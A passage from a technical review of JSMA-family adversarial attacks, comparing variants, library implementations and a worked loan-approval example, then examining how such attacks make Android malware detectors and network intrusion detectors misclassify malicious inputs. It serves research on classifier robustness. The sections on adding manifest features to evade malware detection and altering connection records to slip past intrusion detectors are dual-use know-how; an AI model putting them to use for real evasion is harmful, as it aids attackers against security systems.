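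Training on examples from the strongest attack, Taylor JSMA, gave no better defence against it than training on plain JSMA examples. Taylor JSMA succeeded in 87.36% of attempts against a network trained on its own examples and in 85.08% against one trained on plain JSMA examples.

Crafting examples for 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with plain JSMA, 3,092 with Weighted JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. When Combey and colleagues processed all 1,000 in one batch, the three attacks took about the same time, roughly 250 seconds each, because a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

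They also tested untargeted versions on 1,000 images from GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, again allowing changes to 3.7% of the features. Except for the Maximal versions and the Carlini-Wagner attack, these work by lowering the true class's score:

| Attack | Success | Features changed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, untargeted | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Weighted, untargeted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
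| Taylor, untargeted | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal with probability weights | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

In the table, Taylor JSMA runs 5.5 times as fast as plain JSMA, a gap that is hard to explain by how the two attacks choose features. Each iteration changes two features, and a failed attempt uses all 56 iterations. The success rates and feature counts therefore imply about 14.3 iterations per image for plain JSMA and 9.4 for Taylor, a ratio of only 1.5. The same calculation for MNIST also gives about 1.5, close to the measured speedup of 1.4. Combey and colleagues had to write their own code for the older untargeted attacks on GTSRB, so differences in the code may account for much of the time saved.

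Attacks with higher white-box success did not always fool another network more often. In a separate GTSRB test, Combey and colleagues trained a surrogate on a second network's answers and made each attack change exactly 2% of the features. When the attacks used probabilities, Maximal JSMA fooled the surrogate in 94.9% of attempts and plain JSMA in 88.6%. On the second network, Maximal JSMA succeeded in 56.5% of all attempts, compared with 62.1% for plain JSMA. Taylor JSMA did better than plain JSMA on both networks, with 94.5% on the surrogate and 64.1% on the second network.

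### The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack

Wiyatno and colleagues describe how the L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner narrows down the features it changes:

1. Search for an adversarial example with a small Euclidean distance from the original, changing only the allowed features.
2. If the search succeeds, estimate how much each feature's change contributes, using its derivative times the size of the change.
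3. Remove the feature that contributes least from the allowed set, restore its original value and return to step 1.
4. If the search fails, return the last example that worked.

The search compares the target's logit only with the highest competing logit, so classes with no chance of being the output do not distort it. It can also set each feature to any value in its range, while JSMA with θ = 1 can only push features to an extreme.

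This flexibility takes a lot of computation. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Combey and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 24.97 features on average. That is a third fewer than the 37.45 for Taylor JSMA, although the Taylor figure comes from the much larger test set. Attacking one image with all nine wrong classes as targets took about an hour and a half, compared with 100 seconds for Weighted or Taylor JSMA. (Combey and colleagues count 1,000 attacks in this test, but 100 images with nine targets make 900, and 899 successes out of 900 is exactly 99.89%.)

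The difference was smaller on the traffic signs. Maximal JSMA with probability weights changed two more features on average but succeeded slightly more often, and it finished in under two hours rather than three days.

### Tables with few columns and two classes

Tests of these three versions on tabular data are hard to find. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues lists several adaptations of JSMA for tables, including Adaptive JSMA, but none of these three. It excluded studies that only apply existing attacks, so it could have missed such a test. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five attacks on 11 tabular datasets but does not include any form of JSMA. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies JSMA to sensor and actuator data, but only in its original version. For now, the formulas are the best guide to which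 advantages should carry over to tabular data.

The probability weights should make no difference with two classes, which is the only case that 40 of the 53 studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review consider. If o is the only other class, the weighted score becomes:

S_W(i) = Fₒ × S⁺(i)

Fₒ is the same for every feature and every pair, so Weighted JSMA makes the same choices as the logit version of plain JSMA. The weights would therefore not improve the attack here, although they produced most of the improvement on images.

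The Taylor factor still matters with two classes, but only for numerical columns, because any 0/1 column that can still be increased is at 0 and has its full range left. On a table made up entirely of 0/1 columns, Taylor JSMA is therefore also identical to plain JSMA. On a mixed table, it favours one-hot columns at 0 over numerical columns already partway up, which could produce more rows with two categories switched on at once. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) points out that JSMA leaves unselected columns untouched, which could suit tables, but applies no rules about which rows are valid. The later versions don't add any such rules.

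Maximal JSMA's search over target classes doesn't help when there are only two classes, because making one less likely makes the other more likely. Its ability to both increase and decrease features should be more useful on tabular data than on digit images, since higher savings and a shorter loan may both help a loan applicant.

However, Maximal JSMA moves both features of a pair in the same direction. In the toy model with only savings and duration, it would raise both. With θ = 0.1, the extra savings would narrow the gap by 0.4 and the longer loan would widen it by 0.3, so the gap would narrow by only 0.1. Raising savings and shortening the loan would narrow it by 0.7. A table with many features will usually contain a better pair, but one with few controllable features may not. Choosing one feature at a time, with its own direction, avoids the problem.

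Running time also matters less on a small table. With 20 columns and a 10% budget, JSMA runs for only one iteration, so a better choice of features cannot reduce the number of iterations. The Carlini-Wagner attack can remove at most 62 of the 63 columns in the expanded German credit data, compared with up to 783 of 784 pixels in a digit image. Its running time is therefore a weaker reason to avoid it, and it may give a tighter estimate of how few columns an attacker needs to change. It would still need extra rules to keep one-hot columns at 0 or 1.

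## A worked loan-approval example: size of change against number of features

A small linear model is enough to show the trade-off between step size and the number of changed features. The model and applicant below are invented. Each column ranges from 0 to 1, and its weight is the number of points the score gains over that range.

| Column | Weight | Applicant's value | Room to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
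| Savings | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deposit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Years in job | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Years at address | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This applicant scores 4.75, and the model approves applicants who score at least 6.25, so this applicant is 1.5 points short. To keep the counting simple, the attack selects one feature at a time instead of a pair.

### Changing each feature once

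Raising a feature by θ adds θ times its weight to the score. The weights of a linear model never change, so the attack does best to start with the largest weight and work down. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights in that order, and G for the shortfall. The number of features the attack needs is the smallest k for which:

θ × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) ≥ G

The rule holds as long as θ is no larger than the room each feature has. The table gives the points gained for five step sizes, with the first successful entry in bold:

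| θ | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **2.00** | 3.25 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | **1.95** | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.85 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.30 | **1.60** | 1.80 | 1.90 | 3 |
| 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.44 | **1.52** | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Fails |

With θ = 0.1, the attack fails no matter how many features it can change. The smallest step that can work is the shortfall divided by the sum of all the weights, 1.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.158.

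The attack becomes much more sensitive to θ as θ approaches this minimum. One feature is enough down to θ = 0.375, two down to 0.231, and four down to 0.167, but less than 0.01 below that, even five are too few. An experimenter who tests only 0.2 and 0.1 would see the attack need three features at 0.2 and fail at 0.1.

In this example, increasing the step size θ helps the attack more than changing more features. Doubling θ doubles the points gained, while going from one feature to two adds only 63%, and going from two to four adds 38%. Changing two features at θ = 0.3 gains more than changing all five at θ = 0.2. This is because the weights are unequal. If they were equal, only the product of θ and the number of features would matter.

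As the step gets smaller, the successful attack's total change across all columns rises from 0.5 at θ = 0.5 to 0.6 at θ = 0.3 or 0.2, and to 0.8 at θ = 0.16. This is because each extra feature has a lower weight, so the same movement gains fewer points.

### Selecting the same feature again

Now suppose the attack can change the same feature more than once. To gain 1.5 points, savings must rise by 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375, and it has enough room to do so. At θ = 0.1, each step gains 0.4 points, so the attack succeeds after four steps and changes only savings. Under the single-change rule, the attack failed at the same θ even with all five features.

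| θ | Steps | Total rise in savings | Points above the approval line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

At θ = 0.3, savings reach their maximum partway through the second step. The attack changes one feature in every row of the table, so θ now mainly affects the number of iterations and how far the attack overshoots. The overshoot is always less than one step, but it does not shrink steadily with θ and is larger at 0.16 than at 0.2.

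The number of features now depends on how much room each one has. If savings could rise by only 0.2, they would gain at most 0.8 points, and the attack would have to raise income too. The rule becomes the smallest k for which:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ ≥ G

where r is the room left in each feature. The step size does not appear in this formula at all.

Huawei's MindArmour library (2019) by default lets the attack change each feature up to three times. With θ = 0.1, a feature can then move by 0.3 in total. In the example, the attack would need to change two features, the same number as with a single change of 0.3 per feature.

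### What the libraries mean by θ and γ

CleverHans defines theta as the change to each modified feature. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox defines it as the change to each modified feature "per step" because, unlike CleverHans, it can change the same feature repeatedly until that feature reaches its limit.

CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox both describe gamma as the maximum share of features the attack may change, but they enforce it differently. CleverHans limits the number of feature pairs, while the toolbox counts the distinct features changed so far. Changing the same feature again therefore doesn't count toward the toolbox's limit. It does count in the original algorithm, which limits iterations.

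The three can give different results with the same settings. Suppose each runs on the example with θ = 0.1 and a budget of 100%, changing two features per iteration and choosing the pair with the largest combined weight:

| | Original algorithm | CleverHans | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a feature leaves the search | At 0 or 1 | After one change | At its limit |
| What γ limits | Iterations | Pairs of features | Distinct features |
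| Default θ | None | 1 | 0.1 |
| Default γ | None | 1 | 1 |
| Changes in the example | Savings and income, twice each | Four features, once each | Savings and income, three times each |
| Points gained | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.95 |
| Result | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

A paper that reports only "θ = 0.1, γ = 1" could therefore have used any of these attacks. Comparing the libraries' default settings is just as unreliable, because one library moves a selected feature to its maximum and the other moves it by a tenth of its range.

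Changing features in pairs causes another problem on tables with few columns. With five columns, CleverHans can change at most four, even with γ = 1, so it would fail at θ = 0.16, where the example needs all five. Its documentation calls γ a percentage, but the code expects a fraction, so a 40% budget is entered as 0.4. The code does not check the value, and entering 40 effectively removes the limit.

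### Limits, whole numbers and categories

The rule assumes every feature has room for a full step. Suppose savings are already at 0.95 and the applicant is still 1.5 points short. With θ = 0.5 and one change per feature, raising savings to the maximum gains only 0.2 points. An attack that ranks features by weight alone still changes savings first, then income, which gains another 1.25. The total of 1.45 is not enough, so it must also change the deposit. It changes three features, although income and the deposit alone would have gained 2.0 points. Ranking features by weight times the smaller of θ and the remaining room, as suggested for Taylor JSMA, avoids the wasted change to savings.

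Neither CleverHans nor Torchattacks would prevent it. CleverHans leaves out features that start at their maximum, and Torchattacks leaves out those at 0.99 or above, so both would still consider savings at 0.95. The smallest workable step, θ, also rises from 0.158 to 0.236, because the other four weights add up to 5.5 and have to supply the remaining 1.3 points.

Rounding a whole-number column can undo a successful attack. Suppose the second column is the number of guarantors instead of income. It can be 0, 1 or 2, and the applicant has one, which scales to 0.5. Raising savings and guarantors by θ = 0.24 each adds 0.96 + 0.60 = 1.56 points, and the model approves the loan. But the altered row has 1.48 guarantors. Rounding that to 1 removes the 0.60 points, and the model refuses the loan again.

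Rounding can also make a change larger than θ allows. At θ = 0.3 the row has 1.6 guarantors, which round to 2, so the column moves by 0.5. If the attack may select the same feature repeatedly, rounding after every step can stop the column from moving at all. With θ = 0.1, for example, 1.2 guarantors round back to 1 each time. Rounding only at the end lets the steps add up, but the experimenter must then rerun the model on the rounded row before counting a success. For such columns it is simpler to set the step in whole units, here one guarantor.

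Adding a housing feature to the original five shows the effect of a category. It has one-hot columns for "own", "rent" and "free", with weights of 1, −0.6 and 0. The applicant rents and is still 1.5 points short. Becoming an owner switches "own" on and "rent" off, which gains 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points. This single change in housing is enough for approval, but it alters two columns. An attack that can only increase features would switch "own" on without switching "rent" off, so it would gain only 1 point and produce an applicant who both owns and rents.

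The table now has six features in eight columns, and a 20% budget rounds down to one feature or one column. Changing housing alters one feature but more than one column, so the budget permits it only if the experimenter counts features.

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, γ limits the share of input columns that the attack may change. In *Gamma in JSMA attack*, the user Abhishek2271 asked whether a γ of 0.1 on colour images means a tenth of the pixels or a tenth of all the colour values. The answer was colour values, so the red, green and blue values of one pixel count as three features. One-hot columns also count separately, so an experimenter who wants to allow one change of category must set γ high enough for two columns.

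### When a larger feature budget stops mattering

All these versions of the attack stop as soon as the model outputs the target class. At θ = 0.2 with one change per feature, the attack must change three of the original applicant's features, so budgets (γ) of 60%, 80% and 100% all produce the same altered row. A larger γ can help only when the attack has run out of budget for an applicant.

To see the effect on a success rate, suppose many applicants have the same room as the first one, and their shortfalls are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5 points. The share the attack can get approved is then the points gained, from the first results table, divided by 2.5:

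| Feature budget | Success at θ = 0.2 | Success at θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (1 feature) | 32% | 48% |
| 40% (2 features) | 52% | 78% |
| 60% (3 features) | 64% | 96% |
| 80% (4 features) | 72% | 100% |
| 100% (5 features) | 76% | 100% |

At θ = 0.3, the last increase in the feature budget does not raise the success rate because every attempt has already succeeded. At θ = 0.2, the attack has changed every column it can and 24% of the applicants are still refused. Only a larger step would get them approved. A success rate that levels off below 100% may therefore mean that θ is too small or that the remaining features cannot move far enough, so it does not by itself show that the model is robust.

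For a fixed θ, raising γ cannot lower the white-box success rate on any model, because the attack makes the same changes in the same order and is allowed to make more of them. If a published rate falls as γ rises, the experimenter may have used different rows, retrained the model between runs or turned off early stopping.

Without early stopping, the attack keeps changing features after the applicant is approved, up to the limit set by γ. At θ = 0.2, the attack with early stopping changes three features and leaves the applicant 0.1 points above the approval line. Changing all five would put the applicant 0.4 points above it. The model under attack approves both versions, but another model with a slightly higher approval line might approve only the one with five changes.

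### Where the rule fails for a neural network

In a neural network, the derivatives change after each step, so their starting values can be a poor guide to the effect of a large step. Suppose the derivative for savings is 4 until savings reach 0.7, and 2.4 above that. One step of θ = 0.5 then gains 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52 points instead of the 2.0 that the rule predicts, which is still just enough.

With θ = 0.1 and repeated selection, the attack raises savings twice and recomputes the derivatives. Income, with a derivative of 2.5, now ranks above savings, so the attack switches and raises income three times. The five steps add 1.55 points in total. The smaller step makes the attack change two features instead of one. In the linear example, θ has no effect on the number of features changed once the attack may select them repeatedly.

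Something similar may explain why the attack by Papernot and colleagues changed more pixels when θ was below 1. If their code allowed only one change per pixel, as CleverHans does, that limit would be enough to explain the increase. If it allowed repeated changes, as their pseudocode does, shifts in the derivatives are the more likely cause.

A larger step can even make a successful attack fail. Suppose a moderate rise in savings increases a network's approval score but very high savings reduce it, with a derivative of 8 up to 0.7 and −4 above it. With a budget of one feature, θ = 0.2 gains 1.6 points and succeeds, while θ = 0.5 goes past the peak, gains only 0.4 and fails. The guarantee that a larger γ never lowers the success rate therefore does not extend to θ.

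The derivatives can also miss features that work only in combination. Suppose years in job and years at address have no effect separately, but the network adds 10 times the product of their increases to the score. Raising both by 0.4 would add 1.6 points, enough for approval. But both derivatives are zero at the applicant's current values, so JSMA does not select either feature. Searching for pairs does not help, because a pair's score is based only on the sum of the two separate derivatives. JSMA can therefore fail on a network even when changing two features would succeed.

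## Android malware detectors, where a feature can only be switched on

When every column in a table is 0 or 1, the attacker can't choose the step size θ. A feature at 0 can only go to 1, so θ is always 1, and the only limit left to set is the number of features changed. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to this case in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* and used it against neural networks that label Android apps as malicious or benign. They also restricted the attack to switching features on, never off, so that the malware keeps working.

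### The data and the add-only rule

The data came from DREBIN, a public dataset of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. Each app is a row of 545,333 features, where a 1 means the app has the feature. The features come from the app's code and from its manifest, a file in which the app declares its components and requests permissions.

| Feature class | Source | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
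| Hardware components | Manifest | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | 3,812 |
| App components | Manifest | 218,951 |
| Intents (messages between apps) | Manifest | 6,379 |
| Restricted system calls | Code | 733 |
| Used permissions | Code | 70 |
| Suspicious system calls | Code | 315 |
| Network addresses | Code | 310,447 |

(The classes add up to 545,220, which is 113 short of the stated total.)

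The attack may only add features, because removing one could disable part of the malware. The added features must come from the app's manifest, which accounts for about 43% of the columns. Grosse and colleagues reason that adding a manifest entry takes one extra line and does not interfere with what the app does, whereas changing the code needs more care.

Each app has very few of the possible features. A malicious app has 62 on average, and the middle half of malicious apps have between 35 and 83. Grosse and colleagues therefore capped the attack at 20 additions, which brings the average malicious app to 82, still within that range. A budget set as a percentage of all columns would be misleading. Twenty features are less than 0.004% of the columns, but they increase the average malicious app's total by about a third. A 1% budget would allow 5,453 additions, eight times the number of features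 in the malicious app with the most.

### The selection rule

Write F for the network's probability of "benign" and I for the set of features the attack may add. At each iteration, the attack selects:

the feature j in I with xⱼ = 0 and the largest ∂F/∂xⱼ

It sets that feature to 1 and recomputes the derivatives. It stops when the network outputs "benign", when it has added 20 features, or when no allowed feature has a positive derivative. (The printed pseudocode compares the feature's index with zero instead of its derivative, which must be a slip.)

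An invented row with five features shows what the restrictions rule out:

| Feature | Source | Current value | Derivative of "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manifest | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | Manifest | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | Code | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | Manifest | 1 | 0.12 |
| E | Manifest | 1 | −0.20 |

The attack selects feature B. C has a larger derivative but is ruled out because it belongs to the code, and D is ruled out because it is already on. Switching E off would help most, but the attack can't switch features off. The features that make an app look malicious therefore stay in the row, and the features the attack switches on have to outweigh them.

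This attack is the probability version of JSMA with most of its parts removed. That version ranks features by a single derivative, so the attack doesn't have to search for pairs. It stops considering a feature once its value is 1, so implementations can't differ in how they handle repeated changes to a feature, as they do with smaller steps.

The attack cannot take small steps, because a row with 0.1 of a permission would not be a valid input. Switching a feature on may therefore help evasion less than its derivative predicts, or even hinder it, a drawback that Grosse and colleagues acknowledge.

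### Success rates and the share of malware in training

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks with one to four hidden layers and between 10 and 300 neurons per layer. The white-box success rate, meaning the share of correctly detected malware that the network labelled benign after the attack, ranged from 35.31% to 84.05%. The mean number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. Their text gives the lower end of the success rate as "at least 50%", but three of the networks in their results fall below that.

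Only 4.3% of DREBIN is malware, so they raised its share in the training batches and tested several values. For their main design, with two layers of 200 neurons, the results were:

| Malware in training batches | Malware missed before the attack | False alarms | White-box success | Features added | Malware still detected after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.18% | 0.32% | 78.28% | 10.99 | 18% |
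| 20% | 8.74% | 1.29% | 63.49% | 13.43 | 33% |
| 30% | 9.73% | 1.29% | 63.08% | 14.52 | 33% |
| 40% | 8.13% | 3.19% | 64.01% | 14.84 | 33% |
| 50% | 6.37% | 3.96% | 69.35% | 13.47 | 29% |

The last column accounts for both the malware missed before the attack and the malware that evades detection because of it. With 10% malware in training, the network detects 82.82% of malware before the attack and still detects 21.72% of that portion afterwards, or 18% of all malware.

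Grosse and colleagues conclude that a higher proportion of malware in the training data generally lowers the attack's success rate, with exceptions, but their results show this for only part of the range. Between 30% and 40% malware, the success rate fell for seven of the eight designs they tested at both values. Between 40% and 50%, it rose for six of nine, and the network with two layers of 10 neurons went from 55.88% to 84.05%, the highest rate of all. They report a single result for each setting, so some of these changes may be due to differences between training runs.

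It is also unclear whether the mean number of added features includes failed attempts. If it does, and every failure used all 20 additions, the successful attacks on the main design with 30% malware added 11.3 features on average rather than 14.5. The networks that look hardest to fool also have the highest means, as would be expected if failures were included.

All these rates are below the 97% that JSMA reached on handwritten digits. Grosse and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the difficulty of the malware setting, but the digit attack could also change up to 112 pixels, more than five times as many features as the malware attack could.

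### Defences

They then tested three kinds of defence on the main design. Distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first instead of on the true labels. Both networks divide their logits z by a temperature T before the softmax:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over both classes

With logits of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 60% and 40% at T = 10. The softer labels are meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

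The second defence, adversarial training, gave each network one more round of training with 20, 100 or 250 altered malware rows added. The third, feature reduction, trained new networks on fewer columns to try to limit the attacker's options.

| Defence | Malware in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 40% | 64% | 38.5% |
| Adversarial training, 100 rows | 30% | 73% | 67% |
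| Adversarial training, 250 rows | 30% | 73% | up to 79% |
| Adversarial training, 250 rows | 50% | 69% | 68% |
| Manifest features only | Several values | about 62% | up to 99% |
| The 1,600 most informative features, or fewer | 50% | about 62% | at least 70% |
| The 1,700 most informative features | 50% | about 62% | about 60% |

Some of the success rates reported from before the defences were applied don't match the main results. For the network trained with 30% malware, Grosse and colleagues give 73% in their discussion of adversarial training but 63.08% in the main results. Measured against the lower figure, the 100 extra rows made the network easier to fool. For feature reduction, they use a starting rate of about 62%, but the rate in the main results is 69.35% for the network trained with 50% malware. If they retrained the networks in between, retraining alone can move the success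 rate by seven to ten points, more than adversarial training appeared to achieve.

Distillation's improvement is larger than that, but it came with a sharp rise in missed malware. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of the attack, which stops when no derivative is above zero. Carlini and Wagner found that derivatives on distilled networks can round to zero, so a stronger attack might have fooled the same networks more often.

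Feature reduction mostly backfired. Grosse and colleagues explain that with fewer features, each one has more influence on the output, so the attack needs fewer of them. The manifest-only result probably has a second cause. That network uses no code features, so every column it relies on is one the attacker may switch on. A few reduced networks did slightly better than the original, but not consistently. (One of the reductions drops the two largest feature classes, which should leave about 16,000 columns. They report 49,116.)

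Later defences train on altered rows far more thoroughly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested eight models on another set of 0/1 Android features, using an attack built for such data. The attack succeeded against their undefended network in over 90% of attempts with fewer than 10 changes, and in all of them with 20. It succeeded less often against two adversarially trained networks when only a few changes were allowed, but with no limit on changes it succeeded in 99.45% and 96.62% of attempts.

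Against PAD-SMA, the strongest defence, the attack succeeded in 36.34% of attempts with fewer than 10 changes, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit. In an earlier evaluation, also with no limit, 15 other attacks had success rates below 16.55%.

Rounding may account for part of that gap. Attacks designed for continuous data produce fractional values, which the experimenter has to round to 0 or 1. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi rounded the output of a Carlini-Wagner attack, its success rate against the undefended network was 100% with their own rounding method and 49.45% with the next best. Against PAD-SMA, the success rates were 36.82% and 8.25%. A detector can therefore look robust because the experimenter rounded badly. The attack by Grosse and colleagues needs no rounding because it only sets features to 1.

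### From altered rows to working apps

Grosse and colleagues altered rows of data and argued that apps matching them would still work, but they report no tests of such apps. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues accept that additions to the manifest don't change what the app does, but object that a defender could remove them before classification, for example by looking for permissions that the app requests but never uses. DREBIN lists requested and used permissions as separate classes of feature, so a defender could probably do part of this check on the row itself.

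A more general difficulty is that there is usually no way to turn a row of feature values back into an app. Changing a real app to switch on one feature may also switch on others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Capping the planned changes at 20 therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished app differs from the original in at most 20 columns.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, measured the size of this effect by rerunning the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had built for real apps. As released, it produced only four apps in 100 attempts against DREBIN's linear classifier and none against Sec-SVM, a hardened version. After a repair it always evaded both, but the feature counts were much higher than planned:

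| Detector | Planned feature changes | Actual feature changes | Changes needed when altering only the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN classifier | 5.0 | 20.7 | 1.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 13.3 | 26.6 | 6.2 |

The attack in the last column could remove features as well as add them, so an add-only attack might need more changes. The difference between the column's two rows is what we would expect from the loan example, because Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so no single change helps the attacker much.

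Evading the detector is of no use to an attacker if the app no longer works. Scano and colleagues checked whether altered apps installed, whether they ran without fatal errors, and whether they still made the same system calls as the originals. They compared their own attack, DroidBreaker, with the repaired attack and two other published ones, ADE and AdvDroidZero:

| Attack | Passed installation tests | Ran without fatal errors | Kept the original behaviour |
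|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(For the repaired attack, the paper's text gives 38 in the last column instead of 32.) Many earlier studies tested only installation or a basic launch, and ADE appears flawless if judged by installation alone.

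DroidBreaker's results show that working apps can evade detection almost as well as feature rows edited without building an app. They don't directly confirm the rates Grosse and colleagues reported, because DroidBreaker also hides existing features, which the add-only rule forbids.

Tests on altered rows and tests on altered apps need separate scores, because a row that evades the model may not correspond to a working app. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) make this point in *DeepTrust*, and the competition they won that year tested altered rows and altered apps in separate tracks. Scano and colleagues instead multiply the evasion rate by the share of altered apps that keep their behaviour. In one test against the DREBIN classifier, this lowers AdvDroidZero's success from 84% to 48%, and DroidBreaker's from 94% to 86%. The calculation is valid only if the apps that evade detection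 are as likely to work as the rest.

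## A network intrusion detector with protocol rules

An attacker can lower as well as raise many features of a network record, which allows more freedom than an Android app does, but some features make sense only for one protocol, which limits the possible changes. Sheatsley and colleagues designed Adaptive JSMA for this kind of data. The attack succeeded almost every time, although they had expected protocol rules to make a detector harder to fool. In both the 2020 preprint and the 2022 journal version, they concluded that the rules add no robustness, but an experiment that three of them published between the two versions suggests that they do.

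### The data and the networks

Each record in NSL-KDD describes one connection. It gives the protocol, the service (such as web browsing or file transfer), how the connection ended, the number of bytes sent, and statistics about other recent connections. The label is benign or one of four attack types: denial of service, probing, remote-to-local (R2L), and user-to-root (U2R). In an R2L attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, and in a U2R attack, an ordinary user gains administrator rights. The second dataset, UNSW-NB15, is newer and has nine attack types. The Australian Centre for Cyber Security produced the dataset's traffic with a commercial generator.

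Sheatsley and colleagues split each training set into five parts and trained one network on each part. The NSL-KDD networks have 123 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and five outputs, and each trained on about 25,000 records. Their average test accuracy is 77%. The UNSW-NB15 networks have 196 inputs and ten outputs, and their average accuracy is 75%. The best published results that Sheatsley and colleagues cite are not much higher, at 77.41% for NSL-KDD and 81.34% for UNSW-NB15.

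### Choosing a feature and its direction

Adaptive JSMA checks both saliency maps at every iteration, instead of using only one for the whole run. With a as the derivative for the target class and b for all the others combined, a feature qualifies when:

aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0 (the attack increases it), or
aᵢ < 0 and bᵢ > 0 (the attack decreases it)

The attack then selects the feature with the highest score, |aᵢ| × |bᵢ|. (Both versions of the paper misprint the second line. They use the target's derivative in the sum over the other classes, which would make the condition impossible to meet.)

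With θ = 0.1, Adaptive JSMA would get the applicant in the toy loan example approved by raising savings and then shortening the loan, a combination that Maximal JSMA would not find.

If the attack uses logits, it can overlook features that help only in pairs, because it selects features one at a time.

### Learning the protocol rules

Sheatsley and colleagues call the protocol a primary feature because its value limits what the other features can be. They write each rule as an implication, for example:

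if protocol = TCP, then port is between 1 and 65,535

They did not write the rules for NSL-KDD by hand. A protocol permits a column if at least one training record with that protocol uses the column. File transfer by FTP appears only in TCP records, for instance, so only TCP permits it. The numbers of permitted columns are:

| Type of column | Permitted for TCP | Permitted for UDP | Permitted for ICMP |
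|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 81 | 12 | 14 |
| Content | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Timing | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Host | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| All types | 112 | 27 | 29 |

The basic columns include the services, and the content columns describe what happened inside the connection, such as failed logins. The timing columns summarise connections over a two-second window, and the host columns summarise traffic to the same machine. (For UDP, the itemised list in the appendix has only eight basic columns instead of 12. It omits the byte counts, so it is probably incomplete.)

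These rules can be too strict, since a legal combination may never occur in the training data. They are also loose, because they link each column only to the protocol.

After Adaptive JSMA selects a column, it applies the rules as follows:

1. If the column is itself a protocol, switch the record to that protocol.
2. If only one protocol permits the column, switch to that protocol.
3. If several protocols permit the column but the current one does not, switch to the one with the highest saliency score.
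4. After any switch, set every column that the new protocol does not permit to 0, and search only the permitted columns from then on.

Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of a UDP record whose service is TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol. The saliency map points to changing the service to FTP. FTP is allowed only with TCP, so the attack also switches the protocol from UDP to TCP and sets all non-TCP columns to 0.

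Switching a record from TFTP to FTP changes at least four columns, because TFTP and UDP go from 1 to 0 while FTP and TCP go from 0 to 1. In their preprint, Sheatsley and colleagues include these extra changes when they measure how much the attack altered a record. The procedure removes a column from the search after changing it, so a column moves by at most θ unless a protocol switch resets it.

### White-box results

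In the run they describe in detail, the target class was "benign". Half of the NSL-KDD test set, 11,272 records, was available for the attack. Of these, 4,856 were benign and the network already misclassified another 2,532 as benign, which left 3,884 to attack. The attack fooled this network in 99% of attempts and changed 3.39% of the columns on average, or about 4.18 of 123.

The network had therefore missed 39% of the 6,416 attacks before anyone altered them. At a success rate of 99%, it would detect only about 40 of them afterwards. That is a large drop, but few operators would want to rely on this detector even without the alterations.

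The average of 4.18 is a count of columns, not of the original 41 features. Replacing one TCP service with another changes two columns but only one feature, and switching from TFTP to FTP changes at least four columns but only two features. Many successful attacks may therefore have changed only two or three features. The percentage of columns changed is similar to the 4.02% of pixels that the original attack needed to change on digit images, which was 32 pixels.

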